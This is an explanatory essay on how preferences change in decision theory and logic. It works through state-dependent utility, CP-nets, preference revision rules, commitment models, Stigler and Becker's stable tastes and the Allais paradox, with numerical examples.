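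State-dependent utility explains some changes in preference that a single ranking of outcomes that ignores the state of the world cannot. If the only outcomes are a walk and staying in, such a ranking must put the same one first whatever the weather. It also can't capture the change in the cautious Mr Smith, who ranks sums of money in the same order before and after his wife's death and differs only in the risks he will take to get them.

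### Health, insurance and the archer

This view is usually applied to health and insurance, where the value of money to people plausibly depends on what happens to them. Karni and colleagues say that theories with state-independent preferences cannot analyse decisions about health, life and disability insurance. Baccelli credits the economist Kenneth Arrow with bringing state-dependent utility into the theory of insurance. It causes no particular difficulty there, because insurance economists are not usually trying to discover people's beliefs.

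Suppose a self-employed woman will earn $100,000 next year if she is healthy and nothing if she is ill, each with probability one half. An insurer offers her fair odds, so she gets a dollar if ill for each dollar she gives up if healthy. If x thousand dollars are worth √x to her in either state, she will insure half her income and have $50,000 whether she is healthy or ill.

Now suppose that money is worth 2√x to her in health and √x in illness, because she would be too ill to enjoy most of what it could buy. Her best policy leaves her with $80,000 if she is healthy and $20,000 if she is ill, which gives an expected utility of 0.5 × 2√80 + 0.5 × √20, or about 11.2, compared with about 10.6 for an even split. If she needed expensive care when ill, money might instead be worth twice as much to her in illness, and she would want $20,000 in health and $80,000 in illness. An insurer who assumes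 that a dollar is worth the same to everyone in every state will think she is buying the wrong amount of cover in either case.

A person can also influence her own health, but Savage's framework excludes this because its states are beyond the agent's control. Drèze began to study such cases in 1961. His *Espérance morale avec risque moral* describes an agent who chooses an act in Savage's sense and, at the same time, an unobserved strategy that may influence events, a situation economists call moral hazard.

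One of Drèze's examples, which Baccelli retells, is an archer betting on his own shots. If he is paid to miss, he can miss on purpose. He may also be a bad loser who would not enjoy any money he won by missing. Only the second trait makes his utility state-dependent, but Drèze wanted a theory that covered both.

In Anscombe and Aumann's 1963 framework, chance devices such as coins can decide between acts, and the agent doesn't care whether the coin is tossed before or after the state is known. Drèze gave up this assumption. Suppose a coin decides whether an archer gets $100 for hitting the target or for missing it. He hits it nine times in ten when he tries, and he can always miss on purpose. If the coin is tossed before he shoots, he can aim accordingly, and he wins on average 0.5 × $90 + 0.5 × $100 = $95. If it is tossed afterwards, he wins $50 on average however he shoots. So an agent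 who would rather know the result of the toss early may believe he can influence the state.

Karni (2008), in *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making*, objects that Drèze doesn't say explicitly how the agent exerts this influence. Karni's own theory has actions, which can change the probabilities of what he calls effects, and bets, which pay different sums depending on the effect. In one of his examples, a man learns his cholesterol level from a blood test, then chooses a diet and exercise regimen and buys health and life insurance. The test result is an observation, on which he can base both choices. The regimen is the action, the insurance is the bet, and his later health is the effect.

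Karni also distinguishes between learning a fact and a change in the world. Karni assumes that new information affects choice by changing beliefs but not tastes, so a bad test result makes the man want more insurance only because he now thinks a heart attack is more likely. The heart attack itself, however, can change how much he values money.

To determine the utilities, Karni uses bets whose payoffs exactly offset the direct effect of each state of health on the agent, so that she is equally well off in all of them. People would not want to buy insurance policies with these payoffs. Suppose x thousand dollars are worth 2√x to the self-employed woman in health and √x in illness. She would be equally well off in both with $20,000 in health and $80,000 in illness, but the expected utility of that policy is only about 8.9, compared with 11.2 for her best one. Illness makes money less useful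 to her, so it takes a lot of money to compensate her fully for being ill.

### Preferences relative to circumstances

Logicians have a version of the state-dependent view that uses no numbers. The philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright, in *The Logic of Preference* (1963), holds that someone who prefers p to q would rather have p without q than q without p, with everything else the same. The preference is unconditional if it holds in all other circumstances, and conditional if it holds only in some. The woman prefers walking when it is dry and staying in when it rains, so she has no unconditional preference between the two.

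Johan van Benthem, Patrick Girard and Olivier Roy developed a formal logic of ceteris paribus ("other things being equal") preferences in *Everything Else Being Equal* (2009). They start with one ordering of complete worlds and a set of sentences, Γ, that the agent holds fixed. Two worlds agree on Γ if every sentence in Γ is true in both or false in both. A preference is ceteris paribus if it compares only worlds that agree on Γ.

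Suppose the woman ranks four worlds from best to worst: a walk in dry weather, a dry afternoon at home, a rainy afternoon at home and a walk in the rain. If Γ is empty, she can compare any walk with any afternoon at home, and neither option is better in every comparison. If Γ contains "it is raining", she compares only worlds with the same weather, so walking is better when it is dry and staying home is better when it rains.

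The state-dependent view's two rankings are then two parts of one ordering of worlds, which the rain doesn't change. A defender of the fixed-ranking view could accept the same ordering. In this logic, the two views differ mainly over whether the agent's ranking is the whole ordering or a part of it.

Craig Boutilier and four co-authors developed a more practical tool in *CP-nets* (2004). A conditional preference network, or CP-net, is a diagram of variables. An arrow runs from one variable to another if the agent's preference about the second depends on the value of the first. Each variable has a table that gives the agent's preference among its values, other things being equal, for each combination of values of the variables that point to it. The tables below are for the woman and her walk, with footwear added.

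| Variable | When | Preference |
|---|---|---|
| Weather | always | dry over rain |
| Activity | it is dry | walk over staying in |
| Activity | it is raining | staying in over walk |
| Footwear | she is walking | boots over slippers |
| Footwear | she is staying in | slippers over boots |

She finds her best choice by following the arrows, taking the weather as given because she cannot control it. On a dry afternoon, her best choice from the activity table is to walk, and her best choice from the footwear table is then to wear boots. If it rains, she should stay in and wear slippers. The change in the weather reverses both choices, although the footwear table does not include the weather and none of the preferences in the tables has changed.

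The first row also represents her wish that it were dry, which update alone could not represent. A CP-net can represent this wish because it compares worlds regardless of how plausible they are. Because it ignores plausibility, it can't be used to decide what she should do at noon when the forecast gives a 40% chance of rain.

She can also commit herself to more than she intends by stating a preference "other things being equal". On a dry day, the tables rank walking above staying in when the footwear is the same, so they rank a walk in slippers above an afternoon at home in slippers. If her boots are at the cobbler's, she may well prefer to stay at home. She could make her preference about the activity depend on her footwear, but her preference about footwear already depends on the activity. The arrows would then form a loop, and she could no longer find her best choice by working through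 the tables in order.

### States nobody foresaw

On the state-dependent view, the woman had her ranking for rain before it rained. That is believable because she has seen plenty of rain. But suppose volcanic ash starts to fall on her street, something neither she nor the person modeling her has ever considered. Neither u(x, s) nor the CP-net has an entry for ash, so neither can be used to predict her choice, although she would probably decide at once to stay in.

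We could add a state called "some other weather", but its single ranking would have to cover both a fall of ash and a rainbow. Or we could say that she was always disposed to stay in if ash fell. This may be true, but if our only evidence for the disposition is what she does when ash falls, it doesn't help us predict what she will do. A better answer is that she works out her preference from things she already cares about, such as being able to breathe. But then her ranking for each kind of weather comes from a more basic ranking of what the weather does to her, which brings us back towards the fixed-ranking view.

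Even that answer fails if she discovers something she has never had reason to care about. A 2015 paper by the linguist Anaïs Cadilhac and her co-authors, also called *Preference Change*, describes someone who has never heard of turmeric and prefers fish to soup. One day she eats a delicious soup, asks what is in it and learns about turmeric. She now prefers soup with turmeric to fish, whether or not the fish has turmeric in it.

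The diner used to rank every meal of fish above every meal of soup. Now she prefers fish only when there is no turmeric for the soup, so her old ranking has changed and not just gained an item. Cadilhac and colleagues argue that people can't desire something they have no idea of, so she could not have had this preference before she knew about turmeric. If someone replies that soup with turmeric was always worth more to her and she only had to find out, the ranking they describe belongs to a modeler who knew about turmeric, not to the diner.

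Sometimes the modeler can't list all the possibilities either. In the board game *The Settlers of Catan*, players can attach any condition to a trade of resources, such as a promise of wheat later if the other player doesn't block them. The number of possible offers is unlimited, so nobody can write down a preference for each one before the game. Mareile Drechsler, in a thesis on Savage's theory, likewise lists uncertainty about the state space among the kinds of uncertainty the theory can't accommodate.

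Cadilhac and colleagues extend Boutilier's static model. In their proposal, the agent starts with a small, incomplete set of default preferences, and she adds possibilities and withdraws old preferences only when new evidence requires it. This allows for the turmeric by letting the agent revise her preferences, but the state-dependent view was meant to make such revision unnecessary.

Another of their examples has no unforeseen possibilities. A woman likes smoking but also wants a peaceful, healthy life without her friends nagging her. She decides that the peaceful life matters more, so she prefers not to smoke if she can have that life, and to smoke if she can't. A conditional preference table can represent these preferences. After months without a cigarette, however, she has come to dislike smoking and prefers not to smoke in either case. Her friends haven't changed and she has learned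 nothing new, but the row of the table in which she prefers to smoke is now wrong.

A defender of the state-dependent view could add a variable for how long she has gone without smoking and say that her aversion was always in the table under "several months". But one could explain any change of taste this way, including the mustard eater's, by making the person's history part of the state. The view would then fit every case, and we could no longer use it to tell which changes come from the world and which from the person.

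## The view that events can change the ranking itself

The strongest example for the changed-ranking view is someone like the smoker, who came to dislike cigarettes after months without one. On this view, those months changed what she wants for its own sake, although she learned nothing new. Cadilhac and colleagues also mention children, whose tastes change as they grow up, and people who become vegetarians for their health, who miss bacon at first but gradually lose their taste for it.

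The vegetarian's preferences change twice. When she gives up meat, she still likes bacon and avoids it only because of what she thinks it will do to her. If her doctor told her it was harmless, she would go back to eating it. A few years later, the same news would make no difference, because she no longer likes the taste. Her beliefs about her health explain the first change but not the second.

New surroundings could change the walker in the same way. Suppose she moves to a town where it rains most days. She goes out anyway, because otherwise she would rarely leave the house, and by spring she prefers a walk in the rain to an afternoon indoors. Someone who thinks that only beliefs change could reply that she has merely learned how pleasant wet walks are. This is plausible if she had hardly ever been on one before the move, but not if she had been on hundreds and disliked them all.

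### Changes that information causes but does not justify

Strohmaier and Messerli call a preference fundamental if the agent's other preferences and beliefs don't explain why she holds it and can't justify it. On their account, the ranking itself changes when an agent gains, loses or reverses at least one fundamental preference. They add that information can cause such a change. In their example, a sociable person gets a letter saying that someone they love has died, and loses all interest in going out. The news changes what the reader is like, but it is not evidence that parties are worse than the reader thought.

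This weakens Lang and van der Torre's argument that whatever changes an agent's mind usually affects her beliefs first. The letter may affect the reader's beliefs first, but the reader's new preference for staying at home still doesn't follow from the old ranking and the new belief.

Some philosophers doubt that anyone has fundamental preferences. Richard Bradley points out that even a preference for chocolate over strawberry ice cream depends on what one believes. Strohmaier and Messerli reply that a human mind can store only so many preferences, so if each one rested on another, some would have to rest on each other in a circle. Someone might prefer philosophy to finance because she prefers thought to money, but she can't then use her preference for philosophy to justify preferring thought to money. In practice, people's justifications run out. In another of their examples, Rory prefers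 the smell of old books to Chanel No. 5. She may be able to trace this to a second-hand copy of *Pippi Longstocking* she loved as a child, but that is a cause of her preference, not a reason for it.

Strohmaier and Messerli argue that fundamental preferences change. They take preferences to be mental states that the nervous system realises, so anything that greatly alters the nervous system probably alters some preferences too. Heroin, brain damage and lack of sleep alter it that much, and growing up and pregnancy may do so in a healthy life. They are arguing against the economists George Stigler and Gary Becker, who hold that tastes never change. Their argument makes it likely that some events change people's rankings, but it doesn't establish whether a particular event has. Strohmaier and Messerli also warn that it is too easy to explain any puzzling behaviour by a change of taste.

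### Carrying a change of taste through

A person who starts to enjoy wet walks will probably also change her mind about raincoats, holidays and dogs. In 2007, Bradley proposed a rule for working out these further changes. *Preference change and conservatism* (Till Grüne-Yanoff, 2011) sets out the rule and compares it with a rival.

Bradley uses Jeffrey's framework, in which an agent has a probability p(X) and a desirability v(X) for any proposition X. He starts from a partition, which is a list of propositions A₁, A₂ and so on, exactly one of which is true. The agent may begin by changing the probabilities of the propositions on the list, which is a change of belief, or their desirabilities, which is a change of taste, or both. With a star for values after the change, the new desirability of any other proposition is

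v\*(X) = Σ [v(X and Aᵢ) + v\*(Aᵢ) − v(Aᵢ)] × p\*(Aᵢ | X).

For each Aᵢ, the agent takes the old desirability of X and Aᵢ together, adds any change in the desirability of Aᵢ itself, and multiplies the sum by how likely Aᵢ now is if X is true. Then she adds up the results.

For the walker, the partition could be a dry walk, a wet walk and an afternoon at home, with desirabilities of 2, 0 and 1. When she sees the rain, only the probabilities change. Going out is now certain to mean a wet walk, so its desirability falls from 1.8 to 0, as it does on the fixed-ranking view.

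If only her tastes change, the rule reduces to

v\*(X) = v(X) + Σ [v\*(Aᵢ) − v(Aᵢ)] × p(Aᵢ | X).

Suppose the winter in the rainy town raises the desirability of a wet walk from 0 to 1.5. On a day with a 40% chance of rain, going out used to be worth 1.2 and is now worth 1.2 + 0.4 × 1.5 = 1.8. When rain is certain, going out is worth 1.5 and staying in is still worth 1, so she now prefers to go out even in the rain.

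The rule is correct only if the change leaves her conditional preferences unchanged. For example, given that she is on a wet walk, she must rank boots and slippers as she did before. If the winter has also made her like wet feet, the partition is too coarse, and she has to list wet walks in boots and wet walks in slippers separately. Bradley proved that some partition always works, whatever the agent's beliefs and tastes before and after the change. So the rule doesn't exclude any change in preferences unless we know which partition the change started on.

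Bradley's rule takes new probabilities or desirabilities for the partition as its input. Rain can supply the probabilities, since the woman sees it and becomes certain of it. A wet winter can cause the new desirability of 1.5, but we can't use the rule to calculate that number from the weather. Another woman might spend the same winter in the same town and come to hate wet walks even more.

### One new preference among many

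Grüne-Yanoff gives an example that Bradley's rule doesn't settle. Someone prefers Afghan food to Bangladeshi and Bangladeshi to Chinese. After trying the menus at the Afghan and Chinese restaurants, she comes to prefer Chinese to Afghan. If she keeps both of her other preferences, her preferences will be circular, so she has to give up at least one of those two. Bradley's rule takes the new desirabilities of all three restaurants as input, but she is still trying to work out how she should rank them.

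Sven Ove Hansson proposed a method for this kind of case in 1995. He adapted the AGM theory of belief revision so that the agent takes in a new preference instead of a new fact and otherwise changes her preferences as little as possible. Three strict orders rank Chinese above Afghan.

| New order, best first | Old preferences she gives up |
|---|---|
| Bangladeshi, Chinese, Afghan | Afghan over Chinese, Afghan over Bangladeshi |
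| Chinese, Afghan, Bangladeshi | Afghan over Chinese, Bangladeshi over Chinese |
| Chinese, Bangladeshi, Afghan | all three |

Hansson's method favors the order that reverses the fewest pairs. This rules out the last order, which reverses three, but the other two tie at two each. To break such ties, Hansson lets the input include a list of alternatives whose positions the experience has made easier to change, and the agent changes her preferences about those first. If the meal has had this effect only on Chinese food, she moves Chinese to the top and keeps Afghan above Bangladeshi.

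When several repairs tie for the smallest change, Cadilhac and colleagues' agent instead keeps only the preferences those repairs share. Here, the only shared preference is the new one for Chinese over Afghan food, so she no longer has a view about how Bangladeshi food compares with either.

Grüne-Yanoff gives three reasons for changing as few preferences as possible. It takes effort to work out which preferences to give up and even more effort to get rid of them, especially if they involve appetite or addiction. Old preferences also preserve the results of past reasoning that the agent may have forgotten. And people who keep changing their preferences have trouble making long-term plans and may lose some of their sense of who they are.

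However, which change is smallest depends on whether we count the restaurants whose desirability changes or the pairs whose order reverses. Suppose there is a fourth restaurant, which she likes least. If she moves Afghan from first place to last, she changes the desirability of one restaurant but reverses three pairs. If she moves it to just below Chinese, she also changes the desirability of one restaurant but reverses only two pairs. Grüne-Yanoff prefers to count pairs, because he thinks an agent loses more when she has to give up more comparisons.

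She may also have a good reason to make a larger change. If the Afghan and Bangladeshi restaurants both have a Pakistani chef, whatever put her off one may put her off the other. The last order in the table would then make the most sense. Grüne-Yanoff concedes that Hansson's method doesn't easily accommodate reasons like this.

The input to Hansson's method is a preference, such as "Chinese is better than Afghan". An event like a good meal can lead someone to form that preference, but the method applies only once she has formed it, so we can't use it to determine whether one good meal is enough.

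### Adding and removing links

Logicians in Amsterdam developed another approach, in which something a person hears changes her ranking directly. Van Benthem and Liu (2007), in *Dynamic logic of preference upgrade*, represent a ranking by links between worlds. A link from one world to another means the second is at least as good as the first. If there are links in both directions, the person is indifferent between the two worlds, and if there are none, she can't compare them.

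When an agent accepts a friend's suggestion, "Let's take a trip!", she removes every link from a world with the trip to a world without it. If she was indifferent before, only the links towards the trip remain, so she now prefers to go. But if she couldn't compare going with staying at home, there are no links to remove, and the suggestion has no effect. Van Benthem and Liu think a command should work even then, so they also consider an operation that adds a link from every world without the trip to every world with it. A third operation, which they use for rules about what is normally true, adds these links and removes the opposite ones. It keeps the old order among worlds with the trip and among worlds without it.

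In the simplest case, with one world of each kind, the three operations have the following effects.

| Before | After removing links | After adding links | After doing both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | prefers the trip | indifferent | prefers the trip |
| Cannot compare | cannot compare | prefers the trip | prefers the trip |
| Prefers home | cannot compare | indifferent | prefers the trip |

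Someone who preferred to stay at home can therefore accept a friend's suggestion of a trip without coming to want the trip, because she only stops preferring to stay. If she was instead indifferent at first, and a second friend then suggests staying in, she ends up unable to compare the two options, because she has removed the links in both directions.

Van Benthem and Liu call these changes upgrades. An upgrade changes only the ranking, not the basic facts or the agent's knowledge of them. If she accepts the suggestion and then learns that there are no trains, she will still rank the trip higher while knowing that she can't go, which Van Benthem and Liu call regret.

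The input is a proposition that someone recommends or commands. A friend's remark is an event in the world, so on this account an event can change an agent's ranking without giving her any information about the things she ranks. But the logic assumes that she accepts the remark. In his later survey *For Better or for Worse* (2008), van Benthem gives the example of someone who accepts an instruction to drink beer rather than wine, and he notes that "suggestion" is only an informal name for the operation. Rain doesn't recommend anything, so we could represent the effect of the wet winter as an upgrade in favour of wet walks only because we already know how it affected her.

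Van Benthem also describes an approach in which the ranking comes from criteria. In Dick de Jongh and Fenrong Liu's version, the agent compares things by the first priority on her list on which they differ, as Alice did with cost, quality and neighbourhood. Suppose one house is cheap but shoddy and in a bad area, a second is well built but expensive and in a bad area, and a third is in a good area but expensive and shoddy. If cost comes first and quality second, she ranks the houses in the order listed. If she moves quality ahead of cost, the second house moves to the top and the third stays last.

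Alice never has to repair her ranking, because any order of priorities gives a consistent one. Putting a new priority at the top of the list has the same effect as doing both in the table above. Everything that meets the priority moves above everything that doesn't, and each group keeps its old order. The input is a new list or a change to the old one. Winning the lottery might well lead someone to reorder her priorities, but the logic doesn't connect the money with quality rather than neighbourhood.

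### A change in what motivates

Franz Dietrich and Christian List try to explain where new preferences come from. In their theory, as Strohmaier and Messerli describe it, an agent ranks things by their properties, but only some of those properties motivate her at any time, and these make up her motivational state. She also has a fixed weighing relation, which ranks every set of properties that could motivate her.

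Paris is choosing a degree. Medicine has a great professor but little mathematics, physics has a lot of mathematics but no great professor, and biology has neither. She ranks a degree with both first, then one with only a great professor, then one with only a lot of mathematics, then one with neither. Her ranking of the three degrees depends on which of these properties currently motivate her.

| Properties that motivate her | Ranking of degrees |
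|---|---|
| Both | medicine, then physics, then biology |
| The professor only | medicine first, physics and biology tied |
| The mathematics only | physics first, medicine and biology tied |
| Neither | all three tied |

If Paris stops caring about famous professors, she changes from preferring medicine to preferring physics, although she has learned nothing about either course. An event can cause this kind of change by drawing her attention to something or by placing her among people who care about it. For example, a woman who has watched the rain from her window and still wants to go out might change her mind when the first cold drops run down her neck, because getting wet now matters to her, although she already knew it would happen.

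Strohmaier and Messerli make two objections. The first is that the theory doesn't allow the weighing relation to change. Suppose that Paris had ranked the professor alone first, then neither property, then both, and the mathematics alone last. She would then never prefer physics to medicine, whatever motivated her. The weighing relation would have to change for someone like this to grow to love mathematics, and the theory doesn't explain how that happens. Strohmaier and Messerli see no logical or psychological reason why such a change should be impossible.

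They also doubt that the theory describes fundamental changes, because Paris's preferences among degrees follow from her weighing relation and her motivational state. That makes the theory look much like the state-dependent view, with the relevant state inside the agent. It can explain why someone's preferences change when she moves to a new setting and change back when she leaves. The smoker who used to enjoy cigarettes and now dislikes them is harder to explain. She might have stopped noticing what she liked about smoking, but she might instead notice the same taste as before and now find it unpleasant.

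### Options nobody had conceived of

Some events give people something new to rank. Hansson counts this as one of four kinds of preference change. An agent can gain or lose a preference between two alternatives she already had, or she can gain or lose an alternative.

Cadilhac and colleagues use an incomplete CP-net to represent the preferences of the diner who discovers turmeric. At first it contains two preferences, for fish over soup and for coffee over tea. If she discovered chocolate and liked it, and her other preferences were unaffected, she would just add a preference for having chocolate. But turmeric affects how she ranks the meals. After the revision, she prefers soup if there is turmeric and fish if there isn't, and she still prefers coffee to tea.

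When a new preference conflicts with old ones, Cadilhac and colleagues' agent changes as few of the old ones as possible. If she can choose which to give up, she gives up preferences that depend on many other things before those that depend on few. So the diner can still prefer fish in the cases where she preferred it before.

This makes it debatable how much her ranking has changed. Cadilhac and colleagues think she has withdrawn a general preference for fish over soup. But in later work, Bradley proposes that when an agent becomes aware of a new possibility, she should keep her old attitudes, conditional on the possibilities she already knew about. The diner does this, since she still prefers fish to every soup she had thought of before. The disagreement is about whether she used to prefer fish to soup of any kind or only to the kinds she knew. She didn't know there was any other kind,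 so her preference may not have been definitely one or the other.

The input in this case consists of a new option and a preference about it. An event can supply the option directly, for example when a cook puts a new spice in the soup or somebody invents a new drink. But if the diner had hated turmeric, fish would still have ranked first after the same discovery.

### Which events change which preferences

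Most of these models describe how an agent adjusts her other preferences once one of them has changed. Cadilhac and colleagues say they don't address what causes a new preference. They can describe the smoker's preferences at each stage, but they have to be told that she developed an aversion. We couldn't have predicted from their rules alone whether months without cigarettes would end her craving or make it worse.

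The models do rule out some changes in preference. If the restaurant-goer's new preference for Chinese food led her to change her mind about every cuisine for no further reason, she would break Hansson's rule. But he presents it mainly as a rule for rational agents, so her behaviour might show only that she was not fully rational.

Strohmaier and Messerli want a model that also covers whether a preference changes. In their main example, Paris and another student, Doyle, prefer medicine to physics equally strongly. Both enrol in medicine and witness the tragic death of a patient. Doyle then switches to physics, while Paris stays in medicine. Strohmaier and Messerli stipulate that neither has learned anything relevant, since both already knew that patients die and had a good idea of how witnessing a death would feel.

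They explain the difference by commitment, meaning how hard a preference is to dislodge. Commitment is different from strength. A fickle lover may want someone desperately on Monday and not at all on Wednesday. Most people only weakly prefer $1,010 in the bank to $1,000, but it might take a religious conversion to reverse that preference.

The model assigns a number to the agent's commitment to each preference and to the intensity of each experience. An experience also suggests one or more new preferences. The agent considers every consistent ranking that includes the suggested preferences, and for each she adds up her commitments to the old preferences she would have to abandon. She moves to the ranking with the lowest total, but only if the experience's intensity is at least as great as that total. The death has an intensity of 7 and suggests preferring physics to medicine. Doyle's commitment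 to the opposite preference is 6, so he changes his mind, but Paris's is 8, so she doesn't.

We can use the same method to settle the tie between the restaurants. Suppose the diner's commitment to preferring Afghan over Bangladeshi is 5, Bangladeshi over Chinese is 2, and Afghan over Chinese is 3. Moving Afghan to the bottom and leaving Bangladeshi above Chinese would reverse two preferences with a total commitment of 5 + 3 = 8, while moving Chinese to the top would reverse two with a total of only 2 + 3 = 5. She will therefore move Chinese to the top if the meal has an intensity of at least 5, and otherwise keep her old order.

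Strohmaier and Messerli also think that rational agents should resist small disturbances. A student who reconsidered her degree whenever she got a paper cut would never finish it, and they think it improper to stop liking one's life partner because of the weather. If they are right, an ordinary rain shower probably doesn't change how the walker ranks her outcomes, unless she was barely committed to that ranking. Lightning that struck a tree beside her might change it. She could then stop liking walks, even in sunshine and even if she knew they were no more dangerous than before.

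However, the numbers are hard to obtain. If our only reason for setting Doyle's commitment at 6 is that he switched, the model doesn't explain why he switched. Strohmaier and Messerli suggest measuring intensity by how pleasant or unpleasant an experience is, and commitment by surveying how stable people's preferences are. They admit that accurate measurement would be very difficult, and that it is still an open question whether people have commitments of this kind. Intensity and commitment must also be on the same scale so that the two can be compared. The model also takes as given which preference an experience favors. After a patient's death, one student might be drawn to physics while another becomes more determined to be a doctor.

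The model also fits sudden changes better than slow ones. An agent compares a single experience with her commitments, and the intensities of several mild experiences don't add up. The smoker went without cigarettes for months, and perhaps no single day was intense enough to change her mind. The same is true of a child growing up or a woman getting used to a rainy town. Strohmaier and Messerli acknowledge that existing models, including their own, may not work well for preference changes that come about through the body either, such as those of pregnancy and growing up. These are some of their best examples of events that change what people want.

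## What counts as an outcome

Whether any of these events changes someone's ranking depends on what we take her to be ranking, which depends partly on the model's language, as Lang and van der Torre conceded about the sushi. In the walk example, a language with the terms "walk" and "rain" describes four worlds, and the woman ranks them in the same order at noon and at three. If the language has only "walk", there are two worlds, and she prefers the one with the walk at noon but the one without it at three.

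A modeler who says that the rain changed her ranking may still agree with one who says that it didn't, because the first is describing two worlds and the second four. But we can say less with only two worlds. Rain, a sprained ankle and a sudden dislike of fresh air all move the walk from first place to second, and we need a longer description to say which of them happened.

### Alice's money

Some of the extra words may describe the agent herself. If a model includes the state of the eater's palate as well as the contents of the jar, growing tired of brand A counts as a change in the world. Lang and van der Torre let the modeler decide whether to include the agent in this way.

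To see what this decision affects in Alice's case, suppose she is choosing between two flats. The utility of a flat to her is its quality plus the natural logarithm of the money she has left, in thousands of dollars. The logarithm grows more and more slowly, so each extra dollar matters less the more she has. She starts with $250,000 and then wins $10 million.

| | Flat A | Flat B |
|---|---|---|
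| Price, in thousands | 100 | 200 |
| Quality | 1 | 2 |
| Utility if she has 250 | 1 + ln 150 = 6.01 | 2 + ln 50 = 5.91 |
| Utility if she has 10,250 | 1 + ln 10,150 = 10.23 | 2 + ln 10,050 = 11.22 |

Alice prefers flat A before the lottery and flat B after it. Flat B is one point better in quality and costs $100,000 more. Before she wins, spending the extra money would lower the logarithm by 1.10, which outweighs the one point of quality. Afterwards, it lowers the logarithm by only 0.01. Alice could fairly say that she used to care more about price and now cares more about quality, but the formula has not changed. A prize of $9,000 instead of ten million would have been enough to change her preference, because she starts to prefer flat B once she has about $258,000.

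A second Alice wins nothing but comes to care twice as much about quality. With $250,000, flat A is now worth 2 + 5.01 = 7.01 to her and flat B is worth 4 + 3.91 = 7.91, so, like the first Alice, she prefers flat B. The first Alice would prefer flat A again if she lost her prize, but the second prefers flat B without a prize.

If an outcome is just a flat, both women have reversed their rankings, but if it also includes the money left over, only the second has. This holds whether we count the bank balance as part of Alice or part of the world, as long as the outcome includes it.

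### How to remove any reversal

We can treat the second Alice the same way by including how much she cares about quality in the description of the outcome. "Flat B, for someone who cares a little about quality" and "flat B, for someone who cares a lot" are then two different outcomes, and she may have ranked them differently all along.

A single ranking can represent any reversal of preferences if we describe the outcomes in enough detail. Suppose a man prefers x to y on Monday and y to x on Friday. We replace the two outcomes with four: x on Monday, y on Monday, x on Friday and y on Friday. One ranking can put Monday's x above Monday's y and Friday's y above Friday's x, since these are different pairs. If a utility function represents his preferences on each day, we can combine the two functions into one that depends on both the outcome and the day. Instead of the day, we could use the weather,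 his wealth or the condition of his nervous system.

Strohmaier and Messerli, following Dietrich and List, describe how someone might defend the view that preferences don't change. The defender divides the alternatives finely enough to attribute every apparent change to new information. On this account, the mustard eater has learned whether the jar on the table is the kind that tastes good to him or the kind that no longer does.

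Baccelli and Mongin (2021), in *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?*, discuss two examples from the economist Amartya Sen in which nobody's tastes change. In one, a guest offered a small, a medium and a large slice of cake takes the medium one, but when offered only the small and the medium, she takes the small one. She seems to reverse her preference between small and medium. The reversal disappears if we describe the slices as "the largest" and "the second largest", because she politely takes the second largest both times.

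In the other example, a woman accepts an acquaintance's invitation to tea, but stays at home when he offers her a choice of tea or cocaine. The economist Walter Bossert's model of this case resembles the sushi example. When she accepts the first invitation, she might end up having tea in a house with cocaine or in one without it. She would rather have tea in a house without cocaine than stay at home, but would rather stay at home than have tea in a house with it. She learns from the offer of cocaine that his house has it, so she decides not to go, though she still ranks the three outcomes the same way.

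### Stigler and Becker's stable tastes

Stigler and Becker (1977), in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, made a research programme out of this kind of redescription. They propose that economists treat tastes as stable over time and similar among people, and look for changes in prices and incomes to explain changes in behaviour. In their theory, people ultimately want "commodities" rather than the goods they buy. They produce these commodities for themselves from those goods, their time and their skills.

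One of these commodities is the appreciation of music. The more good music people hear, the more of it they tend to want. The economist Alfred Marshall attributed this to a change in their character or tastes. Stigler and Becker say instead that listening builds skill, so an hour of music produces more appreciation than it used to. Suppose a beginner gets one unit of appreciation from an hour of music, worth 1 to her, while an hour of tennis is worth 1.5, so she plays tennis. After a few years of occasional concerts, she gets two units from an hour of music and chooses it over tennis, although a unit of appreciation is worth the same to her as before.

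Heroin works the other way round. The commodity is euphoria, and each dose increases the amount of heroin needed to produce the same euphoria later. A user therefore ends up with less euphoria but may take more and more heroin, if the demand for euphoria doesn't fall much as it takes more heroin to produce.

They also have an explanation for habit, which looks like an attachment to old ways. Making a decision takes time and effort, so it is often better to repeat the last one. In their example, a shopper searches for a low price and then keeps buying from the same seller even as the price rises. If a search costs C, the price is p just after a search and it rises by a fraction δ with each purchase, she does best to make about √(2C/δp) purchases before she searches again. If a jar of mustard costs $4, a search costs $2 of her time and the price rises by 1% each time, she should buy about ten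 jars before searching again. She might pass up a cheaper jar in the meantime without being especially loyal to the seller.

This differs slightly from the view that only beliefs change, because the music lover has gained a skill as well as information. The woman who came to like wet walks after moving to a rainy town could also have gained a skill, by learning how to dress for the weather and which paths don't flood. An hour in the rain would then give her more of what she had always wanted from a walk.

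Stigler and Becker defend the assumption that tastes are stable as useful, and don't claim to have proved it. They call their hypothesis "trivial" in one sense, since it only asks economists to apply ordinary economic reasoning as widely as they can. They object that changing tastes can explain anything, and that economists usually appeal to them when their analysis has failed. They instead explain fashion, for example, by people's desire for social distinction, which they think accounts for where fashions occur. There are more fashions in clothes than in houses because a new wardrobe costs less than a new house, and there are none in car pistons because nobody sees them.

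Strohmaier and Messerli reply that it is as easy to make arbitrary assumptions about stable tastes as about changing ones. To explain addiction, Stigler and Becker had to assume that there is a commodity called euphoria, that heroin uses up the capacity to produce it, and that demand for it is insensitive to cost. Bradley has suggested that assumptions made to keep tastes fixed may be no better supported by evidence than the changes of taste they replace. Dietrich and List add that the agent in a model with fixed tastes must have beliefs and preferences about far more things than a real person plausibly does.

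### Zero with regret

If we can always add to the description of an outcome, no behaviour can conflict with a fixed ranking. Suppose the first Alice lost her ten million and still wanted flat B on her old budget. That would be good evidence against the formula, unless we added "having once been rich" to the description of the outcome. Tversky warned in 1975 that without limits on how we interpret outcomes, decision theory would be empty as a description of behaviour and as a guide to it.

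The best-known dispute about this is over a puzzle the economist Maurice Allais published in 1953. A person first chooses between a certain 100 million francs and a gamble with a 10% chance of 500 million, an 89% chance of 100 million and a 1% chance of nothing. She then chooses between an 11% chance of 100 million and a 10% chance of 500 million, with nothing otherwise. Allais thought she could reasonably prefer the certain 100 million in the first choice and the 10% chance of 500 million in the second. But nobody who maximises expected utility can strictly prefer both of those options, because each choice depends on whether 0.11 × u(100) is greater than 0.10 × u(500) + 0.01 × u(0).

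The conflict disappears if losing the first gamble leads to "nothing, with regret at having turned down a fortune", which may be much worse than plain nothing. The decision theorist Howard Raiffa complained that this approach no longer treats winning zero in one gamble as the same as winning zero in another.

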